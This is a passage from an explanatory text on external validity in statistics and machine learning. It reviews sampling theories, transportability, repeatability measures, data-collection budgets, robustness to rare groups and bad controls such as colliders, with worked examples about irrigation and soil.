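2^(m − 1) ÷ frequency of the rarest factor

Ten factors that each occur in half of the cases need 512 ÷ 0.5 = 1,024 records. If the rarest factor occurs in 2.5% of cases, they need 512 ÷ 0.025 = 20,480. For many squares, Ribeiro multiplies these counts by the golden ratio, about 1.618, which gives roughly 1,660 and 33,100.

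The rule follows from counting combinations. Nine balanced factors make 512 combinations, and a given one of them occurs together with the tenth factor once in every 512 ÷ (the tenth factor's frequency) records on average. An average of one record per combination doesn't guarantee that every combination occurs. With ten balanced factors, 1,024 random records would miss more than a third of the 1,024 combinations, and it would take about 7,700 records on average to see them all. The rule also treats every factor except the rarest as balanced. If two of the ten independent factors each had a frequency of 2.5%, a given combination of the other eight would occur together with both about once in 410,000 records.

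The requirement also rises steeply when relevant factors are missing from the records. Ribeiro (2021), in *The External Validity of Combinatorial Samples and Populations*, puts the upper limit at m!, the number of ways to order the m factors, which is about 3.6 million for ten factors. For most datasets, the rule is therefore mainly useful as a warning.

### Simulations and real data

Ribeiro tested the theory in simulations with 10 recorded factors, 1,000 runs and a yes-or-no outcome. The simplest version had 3 hidden factors and gave every factor the same frequency and effect. The others had unequal frequencies and effects and 3 to 20 hidden factors, with the number changing from period to period. Some also added correlations of up to 0.5. Ribeiro trained a wide range of algorithms, from regressions to neural networks, on growing samples that added the records in different orders.

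Accuracy on the records outside the sample stayed flat when the records arrived in random order. It rose steeply when they arrived in an order that filled squares, and the gain was larger when the factors were more correlated. Accuracy fell when each record was always followed by a similar one. The choice of algorithm made little difference.

The main test on real data used the UK Biobank, a research database with about 500,000 people and 5,000 variables, to predict who caught COVID-19. The models were about 80% accurate when the records were in random order. With the records in square order, using a quarter of the sample raised accuracy on the unseen records by 10%. However, about 100,000 people had been infected, so a model that always predicted "not infected" would also be about 80% accurate if the test kept that proportion. The initial 80% may therefore reflect no skill, and a measure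 that accounts for the imbalance would have been more informative.

A second test used American COVID-19 case records, which had only a few demographic variables. Ribeiro's tests indicated that many relevant variables were missing. Models predicted the infection rate of each of 1,489 counties from the others, and adding Ribeiro's estimate of the hidden variation as an input reduced their errors. This is a more modest use of the theory, to estimate how much the data leave out.

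Ribeiro (2022), in *Spatio-Causal Patterns of Sample Growth*, applied the same ideas to the American censuses from 1840 to 1940, using 24 algorithms and 10,055 variables to predict whether an occupation would gain members in a given place over the next ten years. For some 60,000 places, the training sample grew from the household to the whole country. Predictions for New York improved little with data from beyond the distance at which its own records completed a square. More uniform places had incomplete squares, and their predictions were more exposed to outside variation. Estimates of how much each variable mattered also became much less certain beyond the distance at which a square was completed.

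The results fit the theory, but they also fit a simpler explanation. New York had many people in many occupations, so its learning curve would flatten early whether or not squares mattered. Comparing places with equally large samples but different numbers of squares would distinguish between the explanations. The paper also reports about 65 billion census records, which can't be right, because eleven censuses of a country with at most 132 million people would contain fewer than 1.5 billion.

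### Does the order of the records change the test?

The largest doubt is about how Ribeiro measured the gains. Each record added to the training sample was removed from the held-out set. This does no harm when records are added in random order, because the remaining held-out records resemble those removed, but they may not when records are added in square order.

Suppose a model is 90% accurate on 800 records of common types and 60% accurate on 200 records of rare types, for an overall accuracy of 84%. If the ordering puts all the rare records into training first, the held-out set contains only common ones, and measured accuracy rises to 90% even if the model has not improved. Ordering the records so that each is similar to the one before it could instead lower measured accuracy by leaving the unusual records until last. A researcher can rule this out by choosing a held-out set before ordering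 the records and scoring every version of the model on it.

This objection doesn't apply to another set of simulations, because there Ribeiro compared estimated effects with the true ones, which don't depend on which records remain. With correlated factors in random order, causal methods did better than a common technique for explaining predictors. When the records came in an order that filled one square at a time, column by column, both did well, and with small samples the explanation technique beat causal methods. So the arrangement of records seems to matter for estimating effects, at least in simulated data.

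### How strong the assumptions are

Ribeiro assumes that the same factors are at work throughout sampling and that there are no measurement errors. The first is a strong assumption for a theory about new conditions. If a pest that never occurred at home is common in the hills and thrives on irrigated land, no analysis of the home records can reveal it. The simulations relax this assumption by changing the number of hidden factors over time, but they hold the effects of the recorded factors constant. They therefore test how well a method finds effects that carry over, but not whether it would detect one that doesn't.

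Another assumption is that hidden factors don't strongly cancel each other. Suppose deep soil adds 5 to the effect of irrigation, a salty layer subtracts 5, and every deep field at home has a salty layer. Irrigation adds 4 on every home field, so its external validity is infinite. In a district with deep soil and no salt, irrigation would add 9. Ribeiro acknowledges that the principle may fail in such cases when the real causes are unobserved.

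A true cause can also look unreliable. According to Ribeiro, the variance of an observed effect should be zero for causes and larger for factors that merely accompany them. But the effect of irrigation varies between 4 and 9, with a variance of 6.25. A tag that has no effect of its own but always accompanies another cause with an effect of 2 would show effects of 2 and 0, with a variance of 1. By variance alone, the tag would look more like a cause than irrigation does. The criterion is useful for finding causes whose effects are the same everywhere, but the effects of many real causes vary.

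No one outside Ribeiro's group seems to have replicated the results yet. The closest thing to an external check is a test of an earlier method by Ribeiro, Neffke and Hausmann (2022) on the National Supported Work program, an American employment scheme whose effects are known from randomized experiments. They report that the method recovered those effects from nonexperimental samples and outperformed statistical, econometric and machine-learning estimators. This is stronger evidence than held-out accuracy, but it comes from one program, and the group was testing its own method.

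### Transportability theory

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a different approach, transportability theory, which starts from knowledge rather than records. The analyst draws a diagram of what causes what and marks every point where the two populations may differ. The analyst then applies rules for manipulating the diagram to determine whether an effect measured in one population can be calculated for the other, and from which data.

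For the fields, the diagram has arrows from irrigation and soil depth to the crop, and a mark on soil depth to show that the hills have a smaller share of deep soil. Nothing else differs, so the effects of 4 and 9 hold in both places. The analyst needs only a soil survey of the hills to calculate the effect of irrigation there, which is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If the hills' climate also changed how crops respond to water, the diagram would need a second mark, on the crop, and the home experiment would no longer be enough.

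Ribeiro objects that the theory requires a correct diagram and a complete list of the differences, which researchers usually lack, and that it gives conditions instead of a measurable quantity. Ribeiro is right about what the theory needs, but Ribeiro's own measure also rests on assumptions about hidden factors. An advantage of the diagram is that other people can inspect it and dispute a particular arrow. It also works better for the experiment on deep fields. An analyst who marks soil depth as a difference learns that the effect on shallow fields is missing, whereas the variance of the observed effects is zero and does not reveal the gap.

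### A measure based on repeating the study

Matteucci and Neumann (2026), in *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, use a more practical definition, in which a study is externally valid if repeating it under comparable conditions gives similar results. They measure this as the probability that two independent repetitions of the same size give results that differ by less than a chosen tolerance. The results don't have to be numbers, and can be, for example, rankings of competing methods.

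To compare two sets of results, the analyst chooses a kernel, a function that scores how alike two results are. The distance between the sets, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is the square root of

average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity across the sets

Suppose a language model solves 6 of 10 chess problems in one study and 8 of 10 in a repetition, and the kernel is 1 for two equal outcomes and 0 for different ones. The kernel averages 0.52 within the first study, 0.68 within the second and 0.56 between the two, so the distance is √(0.52 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.56), or about 0.28. The rule for converting an acceptable average difference into a tolerance gives 0.32 for a difference of 5%. The distance is below that, so the two studies would count as similar.

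The choice of kernel determines which research question a study answers. For rankings, one kernel compares only a particular competitor's position, another compares only which competitors are at the top, and a third compares the whole order. A study can therefore be valid for one question but not another.

Matteucci and Neumann applied the measure to a large collaborative benchmark of language models, published in 2023. They removed models and conditions with too many missing results, which left 45 of the 55 models. They treated the subtasks within each task as a random sample and measured, for example, whether GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, kept its rank when the subtasks changed. For some tasks the measure was close to 1 at any number of subtasks. This can happen when most models fail most subtasks, because the models then tie every time and the results are repeatable but don't show which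 model is better.

The measure also helps researchers decide how many experiments to run. For a given probability, the distance between two repetitions shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of experiments, so halving the allowed distance takes about four times as many. In a simulated study of methods for encoding categorical data, the estimated number of datasets needed was 13 based on 20 preliminary datasets, and 12 based on either 30 or 40.

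These calculations apply only to the pool of conditions the study draws from. Matteucci and Neumann say that extending them to new datasets requires a pool that represents the population of interest. In the fields example, an analyst could repeat the irrigation trial in many districts with deep soil and find an average effect of 9 each time. The measure would be close to 1 because the results agree almost perfectly, but the first trial on shallow soil would show an average effect of 4.

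## Choosing a remedy

An analyst who knows which error dominates can rule out most remedies, because each one acts on only some parts of the error.

| Diagnosis | What reduces the error | What does little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Too few records overall | More records, fewer inputs, a penalty on large weights | More variables with small effects |
| Too few records of a rare combination | Records targeted at that combination, with partial pooling until they arrive | More records in the usual mix |
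| Wrong model form | A different form, such as an added interaction; reweighting, for one particular mix of cases | More records |
| Missing variable | The variable itself or a proxy | More records, a more flexible model, reweighting on the recorded inputs |
| New mix of inputs (covariate shift) | A better model form, reweighting | Reweighting, if some types of case have no records |
| New outcomes for the same inputs (conditional shift) | Outcomes from the new population, or the variable behind the change | Reweighting on the recorded inputs |
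| Confounded effect | A randomized experiment, or a record of the confounder | More records, better forecasts |
| Effect that varies with conditions | Experiments under more conditions, or a record of the factor that changes the effect | A larger experiment under the same conditions |
| Noise floor | Nothing, so report a range or decline to predict | Everything above |

Reporting a range is the right response when the remedy isn't available, for example when nobody can run the experiment and the analyst has only a sensitivity bound, although it doesn't make any error smaller.

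### More records or another variable

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 to spend on records for the earlier predictor, which has 10 inputs, a noise variance of 4 and one missing variable. A record costs 1 without the missing variable and 5 with it. The least-squares formula gives the expected error for each purchase.

| Purchase | Omitted variance of 5.76 | Omitted variance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 records without the variable | 9.76 × (1 + 10/989) = 9.86 | 4.1 × (1 + 10/989) = 4.14 |
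| 200 records with the variable | 4 × (1 + 11/188) = 4.23 | 4.23 |

At these prices, the variable is worth buying if its omitted variance is more than about 0.19. For the variable with an omitted variance of 5.76, even a price of 50 per record would be acceptable, since 20 complete records have an expected error of 9.5. For the variable with an omitted variance of 0.1, complete records become the better purchase once the budget passes about 1,860, because extra records would then remove little estimation error.

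The most expensive mistake is trying to reduce omission error by collecting more of the same records. A million records would cost 1,000 times the budget and lower the error only from 9.86 to 9.76. The births study's registers are a real example, with millions of records but no information about people's plans.

Adding variables when records are scarce is also a mistake. Suppose an analyst has 30 records and could add ten variables that together contribute a variance of 0.5. The expected error is 4.5 × (1 + 10/19) = 6.87 without them and 4 × (1 + 20/9) = 12.89 with them. Adding the ten variables lowers the expected error only above 101 records. A penalty on large weights would reduce the added error.

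### Deciding which variable to measure

An analyst can estimate the omitted variance for the formula by running a pilot on a subset of cases, and can reuse the pilot's records after buying the variable for more cases. But screening many candidates in a small pilot tends to overstate the value of the best one, a problem known as the winner's curse. If an analyst tests 20 irrelevant variables on 50 records, the best of them will typically seem to explain about a tenth of the remaining variance. Testing that variable again on fresh records would expose the error.

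A cheap proxy can be the best choice when the budget is small. Suppose a record with the proxy costs 2, and the proxy reduces the omitted variance from 5.76 to 1. With a budget of 100, the analyst can buy 100 records without the omitted variable (error 10.86), 20 with it (9.5) or 50 with the proxy (6.45). With a budget of 1,000, the error with the proxy is 5.11, and records with the variable itself give a lower error.

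*Optimal Data Collection for Randomized Control Trials* (Carneiro, Lee and Wilhelm, 2016) gives a procedure for choosing which variables to measure in a randomized experiment and how many participants to recruit. The researcher starts with existing data, such as a census, from a similar population that include the outcome and all the candidate variables. For a given number of participants, a search adds one variable at a time, each time the one that explains the most remaining variance in the outcome, until the budget is spent. The researcher repeats the search for other numbers of participants and picks the design with the smallest unexplained variance divided by the number of participants. For two past experiments, Carneiro and colleagues calculate that this procedure would have given the same precision for about 45% less money in one and up to 58% less in the other. The variables must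 have the same variances and correlations in the existing data as in the new population. A pilot study can supply the existing data if it is large enough.

At the same prices, the best data to buy can depend on whether the goal is to estimate an effect or forecast an outcome. Suppose a researcher irrigates a random half of the fields and wants only the average effect. Soil depth then causes no bias and only adds a variance of 9 to the noise variance of 4. The expected squared error of the estimated effect is 4 × 13/1,000 = 0.052 with 1,000 fields and no soil records, and 4 × 4/200 = 0.08 with 200 fields and soil records. The researcher should therefore skip the soil survey, although someone forecasting crops should pay for it. If the effect depends on soil depth, the researcher would also need the survey to estimate the effect in a district with shallower soil.

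### Measuring more only where it helps

An analyst can also collect a variable for only some cases. In active feature acquisition, a policy uses the measurements so far to determine which variable to measure next for each new case and when to stop.

Suppose an app for farmers has data on whether a field is irrigated and what vegetation grows at its edge. The vegetation indicates the soil depth correctly nine times out of ten. The app's average error is 6.69, but it is 4.95 for the 74% of fields where the two clues agree and 11.67 for the 26% where they conflict. Testing the soil only in those 26% lowers the average to 4.70, while testing the same number of fields at random lowers it to 5.99. If no one can test the soil, the app could give no prediction for the fields where the clues conflict.

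A common policy is to measure whichever variable should most reduce uncertainty about the outcome per unit of cost. Because it plans only one step ahead, it can miss a variable that is useless alone but shows which others to measure. *AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with an artificial dataset in which one variable does not help predict the outcome by itself but identifies which block of ten others is informative. With five blocks and no noise, the one-step policy needs an average of 8.9 measurements to always predict the outcome correctly, while the best policy needs 3.25.

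On real data, the one-step policies were often among the best. Planning ahead clearly helped on a clinical trial dataset and on images of clothing, but planners trained by reinforcement learning were often unstable. For diabetes diagnosis, deaths in intensive care and bank marketing, measuring the same fixed set of variables for everyone did about as well as any other method, so it makes sense to try a fixed set first.

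According to *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (2026), the best policy with a limit on average cost does at least as well as the best policy with the same limit on every case, because it can save on easy cases and spend more on hard ones. The medical example in *Sampling-guided exploration of active feature selection policies* (2026) uses the real prices of tests in Canadian dollars. Given those prices, the method favored cheaper tests, ordered the expensive ones for only some patients, and was more accurate than an older method at a similar average cost. In *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026), a policy that weighs expected information against price was tested on hospital records with a budget of $30 per patient. It scored 8% higher than AACO, a planning method that had done well in AFABench.

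None of this helps an analyst who has never recorded the variable. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025) notes that most methods assume complete training records and count acquisition costs only when the model is used. *Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data* (2026) addresses the harder case of training records with gaps. Keeping only the complete records is rarely an option. For example, if each of 20 tests is independently missing from half of the records, only about one record in a million is complete.

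### Collecting records for rare groups

Suppose the analyst records both irrigation and soil depth, and has 100 records from which to estimate the average crop of each type of field separately. How many records to take from each type depends on which error matters.

| Records from each common type | Records from each rare type | Average estimation error over all fields | Estimation error for rare types |
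|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 33 | 17 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

A fully balanced sample is best for the rare types and does no worse on average than random sampling. A mix of the two is best for the average field. The analyst must be able to find rare fields cheaply, which isn't always possible.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, also find that some unequal mixes of groups work about as well as equal shares. They calculated a classifier's accuracy for 117,649 mixes of four groups, assuming normally distributed features. Equal shares gave an average accuracy across the groups of 0.921, and a tenth of all the mixes scored above 0.918. They also derive which change to a given mix would raise accuracy fastest. In tests on images and text, following this direction improved accuracy faster than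 moving straight towards equal shares. But they chose the three starting mixes for this comparison because the theory predicted a large difference there, so the typical gain is probably smaller.

With a very small budget, it may be best to sample only one type of case. *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (2026) proves this, under mild conditions, for pilot experiments that decide which interventions deserve further study. The best pilot favours types of case with a larger expected effect and types that better predict the effect later on. This rule is for deciding what to test next, and a pilot on deep fields alone would still give the wrong effect for shallow ones.

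### Balanced sampling and worst-group training

If new records are unavailable, an analyst can give more weight to the rare cases already in the data. Group-balanced sampling draws equally from every group during training, by repeating rare cases or discarding common ones. Worst-group training, usually called Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), minimizes the error of whichever group has the highest error. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) refits only the last layer of a trained network on balanced data.

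*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on three standard benchmarks. Waterbirds requires models to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photos where the background usually indicates the answer. CelebA requires them to recognize blond hair, which is linked to gender, and CivilComments requires them to detect toxic comments about different identities. The figures are accuracies on the worst group, in percent.

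| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 55.6 | 59.1 |
| Group-balanced sampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 72.0 | 81.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 | 83.4 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 | 83.8 |
| ProME | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 |

ProME, the team's own method, splits the training cases in two by how clearly the network's features place them in the right class, and trains the network to find features that work on both parts. It then refits the last layer of several versions of the network and keeps the best. ProME and DFR need group labels only for a validation set, whereas Group DRO and balanced sampling need them for every training record.

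Any of these methods is much better than ordinary training, but the differences between them are less certain, because the other teams' figures come from their own papers, which used different protocols. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that Group DRO usually corrected models more strongly than DFR but took longer to train. On one artificial dataset, Group DRO got about half of the minority cases right, where ordinary training had got nearly all of them wrong, but accuracy on the majority fell.

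Balancing can't replace missing records. The smallest training group in Waterbirds has 56 images. When Wang and colleagues refitted ProME's last layer on balanced training images, worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 92.5% on balanced validation images. In CelebA, whose smallest training group has 1,387 images, the gap was less than two points. Part of the gap may arise because the network had already fitted the training images. Repeating rare cases can't replace missing records either. In one test by Pan and colleagues, repeating them until the groups were equal left worst-group accuracy unchanged at 0.37, while repeating them towards the calculated mix raised it to 0.54. Their results for discarding common cases contain an error, because they include a worst-group accuracy of 0.837 and a lower average across groups of 0.777.

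Similar methods work on tables of data, even without group labels. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) adapts TabPFN, a pre-trained model that predicts a new case by comparing it with labelled ones. The method clusters the training cases within each outcome class, treats the clusters as groups, and applies worst-group training to only 8,320 of the model's parameters (0.016%). Across five datasets, average worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 72.6%. On census income data from three American states, the average gain was only about four points, and in Massachusetts worst-group accuracy fell from 77.0% to 70.9%.

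The large gain needs careful interpretation because the test groups combine an attribute with the outcome. A model can do better on the rare outcome by predicting it more often, and neither reported measure covers accuracy on the ordinary mix of cases. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) also defines groups partly by outcome in its income data. On that data, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 0.08 to 0.56, and a version that allows for uncertainty within each group reached 0.61.

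If the groups differ in a variable that the predictor lacks, worst-group training only redistributes the omission error between them. Suppose soil depth is in the training records but the app can't use it. Ordinary training predicts 18.8 for irrigated fields, with an error of 5.44 on deep soil and 27.04 on shallow soil. Worst-group training predicts 17, with an error of 13 on both. This reduces the error on shallow soil but raises the average error on irrigated fields from 9.76 to 13.

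The method also assumes that the make-up of each group stays the same. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell by about 34.7% for one of the best methods when the make-up of the minority group changed.

### When a group has no training records

Reweighting and balancing need at least a few cases from each group. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (Ying, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a classifier can sometimes be trained without any labelled cases from one group. Suppose the training data contain landbirds on water, landbirds on land and waterbirds on land, but no waterbirds on water. A model trained on these data learns that a bird on water is never a waterbird. The analyst also has new images that include the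 missing group, with known backgrounds but no labels.

The new water images are a mixture of landbirds, which the training data cover, and waterbirds, which they don't. The method works out what the landbirds contribute and attributes the rest to waterbirds. For an image on water,

chance of a waterbird = 1 − s × r

where s is the share of landbirds among the new water images, and r is how common the image's features are among the training landbirds on water, relative to all the new water images. Ying and colleagues withheld all 1,832 waterbirds on water from the Waterbirds data. In one setting they put 70% of the 2,905 landbirds on water in the training data and left the rest among the new images, so s is about 0.32. An image with r = 1 then has a 68% chance of showing a waterbird, and one with r = 3 has a 3% chance.

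The method needs two strong assumptions. Images with the same label and background must look alike in both datasets, and some features must occur among landbirds on water but never among waterbirds on water. For water images with those features, the chance of a waterbird is zero, so r = 1/s, which gives s. The published algorithm explains how to estimate the group shares for land images but has no step for estimating s, so anyone applying it would have to add one.

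The evidence for Ying and colleagues' method is encouraging but limited. In simulations it beat two simpler methods that mishandle the gap. On Waterbirds it was best in most settings, especially when the training data included many landbirds on water, but it could fall behind both simpler methods when another group was also very small. The paper reports accuracies only in plots, and its theory doesn't cover a new kind of background, such as sky.

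The method wouldn't help with a crop forecast if the records contained no irrigated shallow fields. In the bird example, the missing group has a different outcome from a recorded group, and the new images show what the missing group looks like. New data on irrigated shallow fields wouldn't show how much they yield unless the yields were recorded. The analyst would have to harvest some of these fields, assume that the effects of water and soil can be added together, or decline to predict.

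### Variables that should not be added

An unnecessary variable in a forecasting model costs money and adds a little estimation error, but when the goal is to estimate an effect, it can make a correct estimate wrong. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) covers this problem, which is usually called "bad control".

The classic bad control is a collider, a variable that two other factors both influence. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) repeats a well-known example, in which talent and beauty are unrelated in the population but each helps an actor become a celebrity. A celebrity with little talent is probably beautiful, because an actor with neither quality would be unlikely to become famous. Looking only at celebrities, or adjusting for celebrity status, therefore creates a negative link between talent and beauty although neither affects the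 other.

The same thing can ruin the estimate for irrigation. Suppose the records include soil depth, so a regression correctly finds that irrigation adds 4 units of crop. The analyst then includes the days of hired labour on each field as another input. Watering takes 4 days, harvesting takes one day per unit of crop, and other influences on labour have a variance of 4. The estimated effect of irrigation drops to 0.

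To see why, compare two fields with the same soil and 20 days of labour each. The irrigated one probably used 4 of its days on watering, which left fewer for the harvest, so its crop was probably smaller than irrigated fields usually manage. Holding labour fixed matches unlucky irrigated fields with lucky unirrigated ones. The forecast error meanwhile falls from 4 to 2, so a held-out test would recommend adding the variable. (It would be useless for real forecasts, because nobody knows the harvest labour in advance.)

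The same thing happens with birthweight in the smoking example. Low-weight babies whose mothers didn't smoke are more likely to have some other condition that lowers birthweight, possibly a more dangerous one, so smoking looks protective among low-weight babies.

An analyst can avoid these cases by not adjusting for anything that the treatment or the outcome affects. Researchers disagree about whether to adjust for variables recorded before the treatment. Suppose wealthy farmers are more likely to irrigate and to join a cooperative, and farmers with good soil get larger crops and are also more likely to join. Membership comes before irrigation, but wealth and soil both affect it. *Paradoxical Collider Effect in the Analysis of Non-Communicable Disease Epidemiological Data* (2018) explains that this structure causes no bias without adjustment. Adjusting for membership links wealth to soil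 and creates a bias called M-bias.

*To Adjust or Not to Adjust?* (2014) describes a dispute over whether to adjust for variables recorded before treatment. The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Rosenbaum advised doing so, while Judea Pearl warned that it can introduce bias. Earlier analysis and simulations suggested that the bias is usually small, and *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (2025) adds that it may matter when dependencies are strong and relations are non-linear. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) still called the question open.

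This bias is often small. If every variable is measured in standard deviations, irrigation has no effect, and each of the four links in the cooperative example has a correlation of 0.5, adjusting for membership produces a false effect of −0.07. With correlations of 0.7, the false effect is −0.32. If membership were instead a true confounder, correlated at 0.5 with both irrigation and the crop, leaving it out would produce a false effect of 0.25. When the links are moderate and the analyst can't tell which situation applies, adjusting is usually the smaller risk.
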